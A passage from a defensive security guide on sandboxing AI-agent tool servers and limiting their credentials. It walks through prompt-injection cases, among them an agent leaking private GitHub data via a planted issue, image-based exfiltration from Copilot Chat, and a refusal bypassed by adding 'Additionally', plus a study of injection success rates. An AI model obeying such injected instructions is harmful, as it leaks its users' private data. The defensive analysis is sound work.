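- They identify servers, not repositories. Everyone logs in to GitHub over SSH as the user `git`, so the key still opens every repository that the developer can use.
- They work only for logins. The developer can't use the same constrained key to sign commits.
- They may not distinguish the container from the laptop. Miller warns that forwarding by a tool that doesn't take part in the protocol is invisible to the SSH agent. A plain socket mount is forwarding of this kind, so a key that works on the laptop also works in the container.

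#### Deploy keys

A developer can limit access to one repository with a deploy key, an SSH key pair whose public key she registers with the repository instead of her account. On GitHub, a deploy key can only read the repository unless she grants it write access. It works for Git but not for GitHub's API, so the server still needs its token to read and comment on issues. Deploy keys don't expire, and they keep working after the person who created them leaves the project, so someone has to remove them.

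She could instead give the GitHub token permission to read the repository's code and let Git use it over HTTPS. That means one fewer credential, but anyone who stole the token could also read the code.

| What the container receives | Can code inside copy the key? | What can it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Her personal key file | Yes | Every repository and server that accepts the key |
| Her SSH agent | No | Every repository and server that accepts any key in it |
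| An SSH agent whose only key is constrained to GitHub | No | Every repository that she can use on GitHub |
| A read-only deploy key file | Yes | One repository, for reading |
| A separate SSH agent that holds only the deploy key | No | One repository, for reading |

The separate SSH agent gives the best protection, but it takes more work to set up. For this server, the deploy key file is probably enough, because anyone who copied it could read only one repository.

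#### Forwarding in Docker Sandboxes

A sandbox may forward the SSH agent by default, as Docker Sandboxes does according to Docker's December 2026 documentation. A kit, the package that sets up an agent in Docker Sandboxes, must also request the SSH agent if it uses version 3 of the kit format. This implies that kits using earlier versions get access without requesting it.

Users can turn off SSH agent forwarding by changing the `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled` setting and running `sbx daemon restart`. The `ssh.agentSocketPath` setting selects the socket to forward, so a developer could choose an SSH agent that holds only the deploy key. A sandboxing tool from the Czech internet company Seznam has a safer default and forwards the SSH agent only on request.

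### The container engine's control socket

The Docker daemon receives commands through another socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`. People mount it into a container so that a tool server can start or manage other containers. On Linux the daemon normally runs as root, so a process that can reach this socket can start a new container with the laptop's whole disk mounted and read any file on it. The process can also use `docker inspect` to read the environment variables of every other container.

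Docker Desktop for macOS runs the daemon in a virtual machine, so only the folders that the Mac shares with it are exposed, but these usually include the home directory. Mounting the socket read-only makes no difference, because read-only access protects the socket file, not the daemon that receives the commands.

A container with access to the Docker socket offers almost no protection against malicious code. If a tool server has to manage containers, it should run in a virtual machine with its own Docker daemon. Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine that, according to Collabnix, has no access to the laptop's Docker socket.

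### The cloud metadata address

Suppose the developer's company runs the issue-tracking server on a shared machine in Amazon's cloud. Programs on a cloud machine can get information about it from a metadata service at a fixed address, 169.254.169.254. If the company has given the machine permission to use other cloud services, the metadata service also returns temporary credentials for them. A container on that machine may be able to request these credentials too. A search of files and environment variables won't find them.

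In version 1 of Amazon's metadata service, anyone who can send a simple web request from the machine can get the credentials. If the AI agent has a function for reading web pages, an attacker could inject an instruction to open the metadata address, and the function would return the credentials as text.

Version 2 requires a session token, which the program requests with an HTTP PUT request and includes in every later request. Functions that read web pages rarely send PUT requests. The token can last from one second to six hours, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. The service also rejects PUT requests with an `X-Forwarded-For` header, according to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*. Proxies often add this header, so the rule blocks many token requests sent through them. These measures protect against a function that an attacker has tricked into opening the metadata address, but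 malicious code in the container can send the PUT request itself.

The hop limit sets how many network hops the response carrying the token may make, and is meant to keep the token close to the machine. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* gives a range of 1 to 64. A container on Docker's own network is one hop further away than the machine. With a limit of 1, the response doesn't reach such a container, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site.

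The default limit is 1, but Amazon Linux 2023 raises it to 2 so that containers can use the service. The answer also recommends 2 for containers, because a program that gets no response waits before falling back to version 1. That advice suits containers that need the machine's permissions, but the issue-tracking server doesn't need them, so 1 is the better setting.

The hop limit doesn't protect a machine that still allows version 1, because the container can skip the token. The company should therefore require version 2 as well:

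```bash
aws ec2 modify-instance-metadata-options --instance-id <id> \
  --http-tokens required --http-put-response-hop-limit 1
```

A container can still get the token if it shares the machine's network, as with Docker's `--network host`, because its requests make no extra hop. Amazon's managed container services also provide credentials at other addresses, such as 169.254.170.2. Blocking these addresses for the container is more reliable than the hop limit alone.

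Entro Security's *Shai Hulud 2.0* reports that the worm tried to steal short-term cloud credentials by requesting them from metadata addresses. GitGuardian found that the worm's file for cloud credentials was almost always empty, so it may have had little success.

### Replacing the home mount

The developer can give Git what it needs without mounting her home directory:

1. **List the current mounts.** `docker inspect --format '{{json .Mounts}}' issues` prints them. She looks for her home directory, any folder that contains it, and the sockets of the SSH agent and the Docker daemon.

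2. **Remove the home mount.** The container then uses the home directory in its image, which normally contains none of her files. If a tool server runs outside a container, setting `HOME` to an empty folder isn't enough. That only changes where programs look first, and malicious code can still open `/home/dev/.ssh` by its full path unless the sandbox blocks it.

3. **Create a deploy key.** She runs `ssh-keygen -t ed25519 -f /home/dev/issue-access/deploy_key` and leaves the passphrase empty, because the server has to use the key unattended. She then adds the public key to the repository's settings without write access.

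4. **Choose the other files.** She writes a short `gitconfig` instead of copying her own, which might contain a token. She also makes a `known_hosts` file with only GitHub's host keys, after checking them against the fingerprints that GitHub publishes.

5. **Mount the chosen files and the project folder.** Her command is now as follows, leaving out the storage credential and network settings:

   ```bash
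   docker run --rm -i --name issues -e GITHUB_TOKEN \
     -v /home/dev/src/app:/work:ro \
     -v /home/dev/issue-access/gitconfig:/etc/gitconfig:ro \
     -v /home/dev/issue-access/known_hosts:/etc/ssh/ssh_known_hosts:ro \
     -v /home/dev/issue-access/deploy_key:/keys/deploy_key:ro \
     -e GIT_SSH_COMMAND="ssh -i /keys/deploy_key -o IdentitiesOnly=yes" \
     example/issue-server
   ```

6. **Block the metadata address.** Her egress allowlist already does this if it covers every connection, and not only those that go through a web proxy. On a Linux cloud machine, `sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -d 169.254.169.254 -j DROP` blocks the address for all containers on Docker's networks. If the machine uses IPv6, it needs a similar `ip6tables` rule for Amazon's other metadata address, fd00:ec2::254.

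Some sandboxing products already separate the home directory. Docker Sandboxes gives the agent its own home at `/home/agent`, and Docker says files in folders such as `~/.claude` stay on the laptop. The open-source agent OpenClaw gives a sandboxed agent no access to the user's workspace by default, but OpenClaw's *Configuration* shows that the user must first enable the sandbox.

Some things will probably stop working after the change:

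| What fails | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Git can't verify GitHub's identity | The `known_hosts` file is missing or out of date | Mount a current one, read-only |
| The connection to GitHub times out | The allowlist contains GitHub's API but not its SSH server | Allow `github.com` on port 22 |
| Git reports "dubious ownership" of the project folder | The folder belongs to a different user number | Add `/work` as a `safe.directory` in the mounted `gitconfig` |
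| The server can't install a private package | The registry token was in `~/.npmrc` | Install packages when building the image, using a temporary build secret, so that the running server needs no token |
| A cloud tool finds no credentials | It used `~/.aws` or a similar folder | Supply only the storage credential |
| An Amazon cloud tool starts slowly | It waits for the blocked metadata address | Set `AWS_EC2_METADATA_DISABLED=true` |

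If another program fails, its error message often names the missing file. The developer can copy that file, remove any credential the server doesn't need, and mount the copy.

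## Estimating how much confinement a credential undoes

The developer's issue-tracking server can no longer access her home directory, but it still has the three credentials she deliberately gave it, which are a GitHub token, a storage credential and a deploy key for one repository.

### Reach inside and outside the sandbox

The argument that a credential undoes part of a sandbox's confinement goes like this:

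1. The sandbox controls which local files the server can open, which processes it can affect and which network destinations it can contact.
2. When the server contacts a permitted service, that service decides whether to carry out the request by checking the credential. The container's settings play no part in the decision.
3. The server can therefore do whatever the sandbox permits on the laptop, plus whatever its credentials permit at the services it can contact.
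4. A thief who copies a credential can use it from another computer, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. The credential then works at every service that accepts it.

Suppose the developer's storage credential is a general Amazon key that can also start cloud machines. Code inside the container can't use that permission, because the egress allowlist contains only GitHub and one storage endpoint. But a thief who copies the key can start as many machines as the account allows.

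When an agent uses several tool servers, the estimate has to cover the combined reach of all of them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that network isolation gives limited protection in this case, because the agent carries data from one server to another. Even if two containers have no connection to each other, the agent can read a customer record through the first and email it through the second.

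A misled agent can usually do less than malicious code. The agent can call only the functions the server offers, while code inside the server can send any request the token permits. If the issue tracker's server has no function for deleting a repository, an injected instruction can't make the agent delete one, even if the token allows it. The developer should therefore estimate both cases, using the token's full scope for a malicious server or library and only the part exposed by the server's functions for a misled agent.

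### Where the argument is weaker

Some services check more than the credential. AWS customers can add a condition that rejects an access key unless the request comes from particular network addresses. OAuth has extensions that tie a token to a private key held by the client, which must prove it has that key each time it uses the token. In both cases, a stolen credential is mostly useless elsewhere.

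Neither measure prevents misuse from inside the container, since those requests come from the right address and use the right key. Malicious code can also copy the client's private key along with the token, unless the key is stored where the code can't read it. Address conditions are awkward for a laptop that moves between networks, and hundreds of machines may share an office address.

An egress allowlist also hinders theft, but data can still leave through a permitted service that accepts uploads, such as GitHub. Sometimes a service that only fetches images is enough. In October 2025, a researcher disclosed such a route in Copilot Chat, GitHub's coding assistant. The attacker hid instructions in a pull request, a proposed change to a repository's code. According to Dataconomy (2025), when a developer asked about the pull request, Copilot Chat followed the instructions with that developer's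 permissions and searched their private repositories for keys and source code.

GitHub's web pages normally can't send data to outside sites, but they can load outside images through a GitHub proxy called Camo. The attack encoded the stolen data in a series of image requests, so the traffic went through GitHub's own infrastructure. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* reports that GitHub closed this route by turning off images in Copilot Chat. A list of permitted destinations would have stopped the requests only if it excluded GitHub itself.

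### Listing what a credential permits

To estimate a credential's reach, the developer can answer the same five questions about each one. Suppose she finds the following:

| Question | GitHub token | Storage credential | Deploy key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources does it cover? | 40 repositories | Every folder in the team's storage | One repository |
| Which actions does it permit? | Reading code and issues in all 40; writing to 25 of them; changing settings in the six that she administers | Reading, writing and deleting files | Reading code |
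| How long does it last? | 90 days | No end date | No end date |
| Can it create further access? | Yes, by inviting collaborators to those six repositories | No | No |
| Does it lead back to her laptop or her company's machines? | Yes, through code that they run | Possibly, if a build downloads files from the storage | No |

The server needs to read and comment on issues in one repository, read that repository's code and read one storage folder, so any other access its credentials grant is excess. Her setup is not unusual, if Hush Security's study of public configuration files is a guide. Help Net Security reports that 53% of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify covered a whole organization, account, workspace or database, and 80% of those with a defined expiration policy didn't expire by default.

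GitHub's older "classic" tokens can't be limited to chosen repositories. To find out what hers permits, she can use GitHub's command-line tool in a Bash or Zsh terminal outside the container:

```bash
read -rs GH_TOKEN && export GH_TOKEN    # paste the token, press Enter
gh api -i user | grep -iE 'x-oauth-scopes|token-expiration'
gh api --paginate user/repos --jq '.[].full_name' | wc -l
unset GH_TOKEN
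```

The first line reads the token without displaying it or saving it in the shell history. The second shows the token's scopes and any expiry date, and the third counts the repositories that her account can access. That count includes repositories she can only read, and the token can't write to those because a token never permits more than its owner's account does. For a cloud credential, she has to look up the policies attached to the account or role behind it.

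#### Further access

The last two questions in the table matter most, because a "yes" to either can mean that the other answers understate the risk. For example, an attacker with a 90-day token that can invite collaborators can invite their own account, accept the invitation, and keep access after the token expires, until somebody notices the extra account. A cloud credential that can create keys or user accounts has the same effect. Replacing the original credential doesn't remove the new access.

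#### Ways back to the host

A tool server with a token that can change code can affect any machine that later runs that code. The developer might pull the latest version to her laptop and run its tests outside the container, with access to her home directory. The sandbox stops the tool server from writing to her disk directly, but the change still gets there through GitHub.

A continuous integration (CI) system, which builds and tests code automatically after each change, runs the pushed code without waiting for the developer. Khan explains in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that GitHub workflows running on a repository's own branches can read the secrets stored for them. An attacker who can push to a branch may therefore be able to collect deployment passwords that the GitHub token doesn't give access to. GitHub requires a separate permission to edit workflow files, but this doesn't help if an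 existing workflow runs a script that the attacker can edit. If the company runs its CI jobs on its own machines, the attacker's code also runs inside its network.

In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos considers a developer who has taken the usual precautions of a sandbox and a short-lived, limited-scope token. Haulos doesn't think these are enough when the agent can reach both the source code and the CI system.

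A cloud administration role can undo a sandbox more directly. If the tool server runs on a cloud machine, a credential that can administer that machine may let the server run commands outside its container. The credential may also let the server edit the cloud firewall, including the egress allowlist if the company enforces it there.

### Counting repository-hours

A rough number makes it easier to compare setups. One repository-hour is access to one repository for one hour:

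- exposure after theft = repositories covered × hours until the token stops working
- exposure to misuse in place = repositories covered × hours that the session lasts

The developer's classic token covers 40 repositories for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, which gives 86,400 repository-hours. The table compares it with narrower tokens and with a credential broker, which keeps the token outside the container. The last column assumes an eight-hour working session.

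| Setup | After theft | Misuse in place |
|---|---|---|
| Token for 40 repositories, lasting 90 days | 40 × 2,160 = 86,400 | 40 × 8 = 320 |
| Token for one repository, lasting 30 days | 1 × 720 = 720 | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| Token for one repository, lasting one hour and renewed every hour | 1 × 1 = 1 for each stolen token | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| Broker that holds the 40-repository token | 0, as long as the broker keeps it secret | 40 × 8 = 320 |
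| Broker that holds a one-repository token | 0, as long as the broker keeps it secret | 1 × 8 = 8 |

The broker figures assume that it approves everything the token permits. A stricter broker would do better.

Replacing the broad token with the 30-day one cuts the exposure after theft by a factor of 120. Covering fewer repositories accounts for a factor of 40, and expiring sooner for a factor of three. Only covering fewer repositories also reduces misuse in place. A broker with the broad token leaves nothing to steal but still allows up to 320 repository-hours of misuse every working day.

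The theft figures are upper limits because they assume that someone steals the token on the day GitHub issues it and that nobody revokes it. If the developer revoked the broad token two days after the theft, the exposure would be 40 repositories × 48 hours, or 1,920 repository-hours. For a long-lived token, quick detection can matter more than the expiry date.

#### What the number leaves out

A count of repository-hours gives every action the same weight, although reading a bug report does less harm than deleting a release. The developer can partly correct for this by counting each level of permission separately. Since her account can write to 25 of the 40 repositories and administer six, the broad token gives 86,400 repository-hours of reading, 54,000 of writing and 12,960 of administration. A replacement token that can only read code and comment on issues reduces the administration figure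 to zero.

The number also doesn't account for what the repositories contain. One that holds the company's billing code may matter more than the other 39 together. The number can also overstate the harm a credential allows, as it does for the deploy key. The key has no end date, so its repository-hours grow for as long as it exists, reaching 8,760 after a year. But it can only read one repository, and once a thief has copied the code, the later hours give them only new commits.

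A program can copy 40 repositories in minutes, so an attacker with a one-hour token has plenty of time to steal everything the token covers. Short lifetimes help more against slower attacks, such as watching for new code for weeks or waiting for a good moment to change a release. For one-time copying, the number of repositories is a better measure of exposure than repository-hours.

Finally, the calculation does not account for how likely an attack is. A 90-day token used only by reviewed code may be safer than a one-day token used by an agent that reads messages from strangers all day.

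### The GitHub tool server demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the best-known case of a tool server's broad token exposing private data, a demonstration from May 2025. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, using a test account with a Pac-Man game in a public repository and personal information in several private ones.

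They then posted an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user could. The issue praised the project, complained that its author wasn't well known, and asked for details about the author and a list of their other repositories. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, did what the issue asked. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request, which anyone could read, named the private project "Jupiter Star" and revealed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

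GitHub carried out valid requests from an account that was entitled to make them. The attackers did not steal the token or exploit a bug in the server. A container with an egress allowlist would not have stopped them, because all the traffic went to GitHub. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so a careful user could have refused the pull request. However, Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

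Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The broad token supplied the first and third because it could read the private repositories and write to a public one.

#### GitHub's response

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server, because the weakness was in how agents combine trusted and untrusted data. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, looked for a reply from GitHub and found none. In August 2025, a user filed a report reproducing the attack, but it went stale without an official answer.

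GitHub changed the server over the following months. It announced secret scanning for the remote version in August (GitHub, 2025), added several controls in December (GitHub, 2025), and began matching functions to a token's scopes in January (GitHub, 2026).

| Change | Would it have stopped the demonstration? |
|---|---|
| The remote server blocks tool calls that would put a recognized secret into a public repository | No: a salary isn't a credential |
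| The server removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests | Probably not: the instructions were ordinary text |
| An optional "lockdown mode" withholds public-repository content from people who can't push code there | Yes, if the user had turned it on |
| Users can choose single functions instead of whole groups | Yes, if the user had left out the functions that write to repositories |
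| The server hides functions that a classic token's scopes don't permit | No: the token permitted all of them |

Lockdown mode addresses the attack most directly, but it also blocks most bug reports from the public, because the server returns an error for any issue whose author can't push code. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called an early proposal for such a filter interesting but crude for this reason. The mode also had a flaw when several people shared one server over HTTP, which ran every user's lockdown queries with the credentials of the first person to connect, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package*.

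None of these changes reduces what the token permits. Hiding a function restrains the agent, but malicious code in the server could still use the token to call GitHub's API directly. For fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to selected repositories, GitHub's server shows every function, and the API refuses any call the token doesn't permit, whether it comes from the agent, a malicious library or someone who stole the token.

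Invariant Labs also recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sell software that can enforce this by examining tool calls. With the developer's broad token, this limit would reduce a misled agent's exposure from 320 repository-hours to 8. Theft of the token would still expose 86,400 repository-hours, because the thief could call GitHub without going through the tool server, where the limit is enforced.

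A token limited to her one private repository would block the attack at two points, because strangers can't open issues there and the agent couldn't use the token to post publicly. A log file from a customer could still contain hostile text, but the agent would need another way to send the data out.

### A similar leak in GitHub's own workflows

In July 2026 the security company Noma published a similar attack, "GitLost", on GitHub Agentic Workflows. These are automated jobs in which an agent reads issues and acts on a repository. Noma's test workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue, and it could post public comments. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow could also read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones.

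The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It asked, among other things, what the README files of several repositories contained. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent posted two of them in a public comment, one from a private repository and one from a public one. MCP Directory's *GitLost* identifies the component that leaked the data as an MCP server.

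GitHub had built defences against this. Its model refused the malicious instruction alone, but complied when the researchers put "Additionally" in front of it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that GitHub's guidance already told users to grant as few permissions as possible. The test workflow didn't follow that advice, and Noma attacked only its own repositories, so the case doesn't show how many real organizations have a workflow like this.

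Noma asked GitHub to add a warning about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub hadn't done so when The Next Web published *GitLost*, and it didn't answer questions from the technology news site The Register. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from the security vendor Kiteworks, says GitHub updated its documentation afterwards.

### How often agents misuse what they can reach

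Both demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often attacks succeed, using a test system called GrantBox. They connected agents to ten existing MCP servers with 122 functions in total, for tasks such as managing Alibaba cloud machines, sending email and editing files. Earlier tests had mostly used simplified tools written for testing.

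A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of between five and six functions each. It also generated 50 malicious requests and gave each a plausible reason. These were meant to copy data out, disrupt cloud services, delete data, tamper with a user's work or use up resources. GrantBox inserted them into an agent's work as prompt injections from outside content. For each ordinary request, the researchers picked five malicious ones at random, which made 500 attacks per model in each of two modes. In the first mode, ReAct, the agent chose each function after seeing the previous result. In the second, it wrote a complete plan before starting.

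| Model | Attacks that succeeded, choosing step by step | Attacks that succeeded, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.8%. Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because an injected instruction stood out against the existing plan. The models were more cautious about severe actions, such as deleting data or disrupting a cloud service, and sometimes asked for confirmation. They were more willing to make small changes, such as marking an unfinished task as done. This caution does little to protect the developer, because copying a log file into a comment looks routine.

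GrantBox ran the tool servers in a container that the researchers could reset after an attack. That protects the test machine, but resetting a container doesn't bring back a cloud machine that an agent has deleted.

The 84.8% figure is a poor estimate of the chance that an agent will be compromised. Every test included an injection designed to be persuasive, while most of what a real agent reads is harmless. Zhang and colleagues used no defences and don't explain how they decided that an attack had succeeded. The 4,000 attacks reuse the same 50 malicious requests, so they are less varied than 4,000 distinct requests would be. Newer models may also behave differently.

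The study didn't compare broad credentials with narrow ones either, so it doesn't show how much harm a smaller scope would have prevented. Its results do give the developer a reason to leave the model's judgement out of her estimate and assume that an agent that reads a well-written injection will use whatever permissions it has.

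## Storing secrets in OS keychains and secret managers

The developer has replaced the GitHub token she found in plaintext during her inventory, and now needs a better place to store the new one. An OS keychain is the operating system's store for secrets. On macOS this is Keychain, on Windows it is Credential Manager, and on Linux it is a program that implements the Secret Service interface. A secret manager is a separate service or vault, such as 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager, that releases secrets to authenticated programs.

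Either one protects the token if someone steals the laptop's disk or copies a backup. But the npm malware described earlier ran under its victims' own accounts, often while they were logged in. Protection against such malware depends on whether the user's other programs can read the entry, and the three operating systems handle this differently.

### Which programs can read an entry

#### macOS

macOS has two keychains, which Apple's *TN3137* calls the file-based keychain and the data protection keychain.

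In the file-based keychain, each entry has an access control list of the programs that can use it without a prompt. By default, only the program that created an entry can decrypt it without a prompt, as Apple's *SecAccessCreate* explains. When an unlisted program requests the secret, macOS lets the user choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow, according to Apple's *Access Control Lists*, and "Always Allow" adds the program to the list. macOS also prompts the user when a program tries to change the list, so malware can't add itself without triggering a prompt.

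This works less well for tool servers, many of which are Python scripts, because macOS treats the Python interpreter as the program, whichever script it is running. According to the PyPI page for `keyring`, a Python library that reads and writes keychain entries, any script run under the same Python executable can read the library's entries without a prompt. Two tool servers that share a Python installation outside a container can therefore read each other's secrets.

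Scripts often access the macOS Keychain with `security`, a built-in command-line tool. An entry created with `security` normally allows the tool to read it again without prompting the user, and any program can run the tool. Attackers use it to collect passwords, so Elastic's *Keychain Password Retrieval via Command Line* describes a rule that detects the command among running processes.

Some software turns the check off. For example, a Rust library on docs.rs creates entries that any program the user runs can read. Its developers did this because the list identifies a program by a hash that changes with every rebuild, so each new version would lose access.

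The developer can see an entry's list in the Keychain Access application, under Access Control. Quinn explains in *Login Keychain Access Autmation* that macOS also checks "partition lists", which Keychain Access doesn't display, so a program may still cause prompts after she has added it to the list.

The data protection keychain is stricter than the file-based keychain. It grants access based on a program's code signature, and only apps from the same developer can share entries, according to Apple's *Keychain data protection*. Command-line tools usually lack the app-like packaging this requires, so most tool servers and scripts have to use the file-based keychain.

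#### Windows

Windows Credential Manager stores API keys and tokens as generic credentials, which user processes can read and write, according to Microsoft's *Kinds of Credentials*. Applications can also save domain passwords, which are used to sign in to a company network, but only the Local Security Authority, a system process, can read them back.

Windows has a general encryption service for such data, the Data Protection API (DPAPI). NAI Labs' *Windows Data Protection* (2001) explains that DPAPI protects its master key with the user's logon password, so any program running under that account can decrypt the data. An application can add its own secret, but then it has to store that secret somewhere safe. Microsoft's *Some choices for encrypting data* (2024) confirms that DPAPI still works per user or per machine, not per program.

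#### Linux

Linux programs contact the Secret Service over the D-Bus session bus, which programs in a login session use to exchange messages. The Secret Service specification, *Secret Service API Draft* (Walter and Leupold, 2026), doesn't require any access control, so a service may let every program read an entry that one program has unlocked. It may also leave an entry's search attributes unencrypted, so secrets should never go in them.

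GNOME Keyring, one of the main implementations, is meant to protect secrets from other users and from anyone who steals the disk. Its developers consider it "security theater" to suggest that one application can hide information from another in the same session.

This behaviour received a vulnerability number in 2018. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2018-19358*, GNOME Keyring's developers disputed it, arguing that untrusted applications must not be able to access the session bus. Red Hat agreed that the fault wasn't in GNOME Keyring, because a Linux desktop can't fully separate a user's applications without sandboxes or containers.

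| Store | What protects an entry on disk | Can another program of the same user read it after login? |
|---|---|---|
| macOS file-based keychain | Encryption based on the user's password | Only if the entry's list includes it or the user approves a prompt |
| macOS data protection keychain | Encryption with keys that the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, protects | No, unless it comes from the same developer and has the right signature |
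| Windows Credential Manager, generic credentials | Encryption based on the user's logon credentials | Yes |
| Linux Secret Service | Usually encryption with a password, often the login password | Usually yes, once the user has unlocked the collection |

Docker recommends keychains partly because they control access "per application". That is accurate for macOS, with the exceptions above, but not for the other two systems.

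### Why a container can't reach the keychain

A container normally can't use the host's keychain. On macOS and Windows, Docker runs Linux containers in a virtual machine, where the host's keychain functions don't exist. On Linux, the container can't reach the session bus unless someone mounts its socket.

Mounting that socket so that a tool server can fetch its own token would be much worse than passing it the token. If the developer's keyring holds 30 unlocked entries, the server could probably read them all, and they might include the token for GitHub's command-line tool and the key that protects her browser's saved passwords. On most Linux desktops, programs can also use the session bus to have systemd, the background service manager, start a process on the laptop, outside the container.

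She could instead run a separate keyring inside the container. The PyPI instructions for this use Docker's `--privileged` option, which removes most of the container's isolation. The server also needs the keyring unlocked, which requires a password, so the container ends up with everything needed to read the secret.

It is safer to fetch the secret outside the container and pass in only that one value.

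### Machines without a keychain

Headless servers, which nobody logs in to through a desktop, often have no Secret Service running. Automated build systems and some Linux installations under Windows have the same problem.

When no Secret Service is running, Docker Sandboxes automatically stores secrets in a file under `~/.config/com.docker.sandboxes`, in a directory that only the owner can open. It prints a notice that file permissions protect the secret "rather than a password", but this is easy to miss in a script's output. If a Secret Service starts later, new secrets go into it, but the old ones may still be in the file, so it's worth checking.

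GitHub's command-line tool behaves similarly and falls back to a file with mode 0600. `gh auth status` shows which store it is using.

NVIDIA took a simpler approach in early versions of NemoClaw, its tool for running agents in sandboxes. An earlier edition of *Credential Storage* describes storing credentials in a plaintext file, `~/.nemoclaw/credentials.json`, with mode 0600 in a directory with mode 0700. NemoClaw didn't use the OS keychain even where one was available, but it refused to store the file if the home directory was set to an unsafe location such as `/tmp`.

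NVIDIA has since replaced this design. NemoClaw now gives new credentials to a gateway outside the sandbox, and its command-line tools can list the names of stored credentials but can't read their values, according to the current edition of NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*. An upgraded installation may still have the old file, because NemoClaw removes an entry only after confirming that the gateway has it and keeps entries it doesn't recognize. After running `nemohermes onboard` to complete the migration, the user should check whether the file still exists.

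A file with owner-only permissions is a reasonable fallback. On Linux, malware running under the same account can read the file about as easily as an unlocked keyring. The file offers less protection than a keyring if someone copies the disk or a backup, so the machine should have full-disk encryption and its backups should exclude the file. Disk encryption doesn't protect the file while the machine is running, because the disk is already unlocked.

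### Fetching a secret when the server starts

With runtime injection, the configuration file contains a reference to the secret, and a wrapper program replaces the reference with the real value when the server starts. 1Password's command-line tool, `op`, has a `run` command for this. The developer's entry would become:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "command": "op",
      "args": ["run", "--",
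               "docker", "run", "--rm", "-i", "--name", "issues",
               "-e", "GITHUB_TOKEN", "example/issue-server"],
      "env": { "GITHUB_TOKEN": "op://Work/issue-server/token" }
    }
  }
}
```

This leaves out the mounts and network settings from earlier. When her host application starts the server:

1. The host application reads the file and starts `op` with the reference in `GITHUB_TOKEN`.
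2. `op` finds the variable whose value begins with `op://`. The rest of the value names the vault, the item and the field.
3. `op` authenticates to 1Password. On a laptop, the 1Password application may ask the developer for a fingerprint or password.
4. `op` fetches the token and starts `docker` with the real value in `GITHUB_TOKEN`.
5. `docker` passes the value to the Docker daemon, which starts the tool server with it.

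She can now commit the configuration file, because the reference is useless to anyone who can't open the vault. If someone removes `op run` from the command, the server receives the text of the reference as its token, and GitHub rejects it.

The running server is no better protected than before. The token is still in its environment, where any code in the server can read it, and this command still prints it:

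```bash
docker inspect --format '{{json .Config.Env}}' issues
```

#### Other wrappers

Astrix's MCP Secret Wrapper does the same with AWS Secrets Manager, the only vault it supported at its release. Skverer's claim that it leaves no exposed secrets on the host machine is therefore too strong. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't narrow a secret's scope or shorten its lifetime, and suggests having the vault replace secrets automatically. But a server that received its token at start-up would keep using the old one until it restarted.

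A short script can do the same job with an OS keychain. On macOS, the developer could store the token with the following command, which prompts for the value if `-w` comes last:

```bash
security add-generic-password -a "$USER" -s issue-server -w
```

Her configuration file would then start this script instead of `docker`:

```bash
#!/bin/sh
GITHUB_TOKEN=$(security find-generic-password -s issue-server -w) || exit 1
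export GITHUB_TOKEN
exec docker run --rm -i --name issues -e GITHUB_TOKEN example/issue-server
```

On Linux, `secret-tool lookup service issue-server` can replace the `security` command if she stored the token with the same attribute.

The script has to keep the token out of command-line arguments. *Security model*, a document for the small macOS tool mxkey, acknowledges that mxkey's wrapper briefly exposes secrets there, but notes that an attacker running as the same user could read the keychain directly anyway. For important secrets, mxkey can create an entry that doesn't trust `security`, so that macOS asks for confirmation at every read. This suits a server that starts once a day better than one that restarts every few minutes.

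Two practical problems are common to all wrappers:

- **Extra output.** If a wrapper prints a greeting or warning to standard output, the host application may fail to read the server's replies.
- **Slow approval.** If the wrapper waits for a fingerprint, the host application may give up on the server before the user responds.

#### Host applications that store secrets themselves

Some host applications prompt for the secret and store it themselves, so they don't need a wrapper. VS Code does this with its `${input:NAME}` setting. In Docker Sandboxes, `sbx secret set github` prompts for a token and stores it in the OS keychain. Docker can then add the token to requests outside the sandbox, so the agent doesn't receive it.

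`sbx secret import` copies API keys from the user's existing environment variables into the keychain. It doesn't edit the shell startup file that set them, so the user has to delete the plaintext keys from it.

### The credential that opens the vault

A wrapper has to prove its identity before the vault releases anything, so it needs a credential of its own.

On a laptop, the user can unlock the vault. Logging in usually unlocks the keychain, and 1Password can ask for a fingerprint. The vault then stays unlocked for a while, and malware running under the same account may be able to send it requests during that time.

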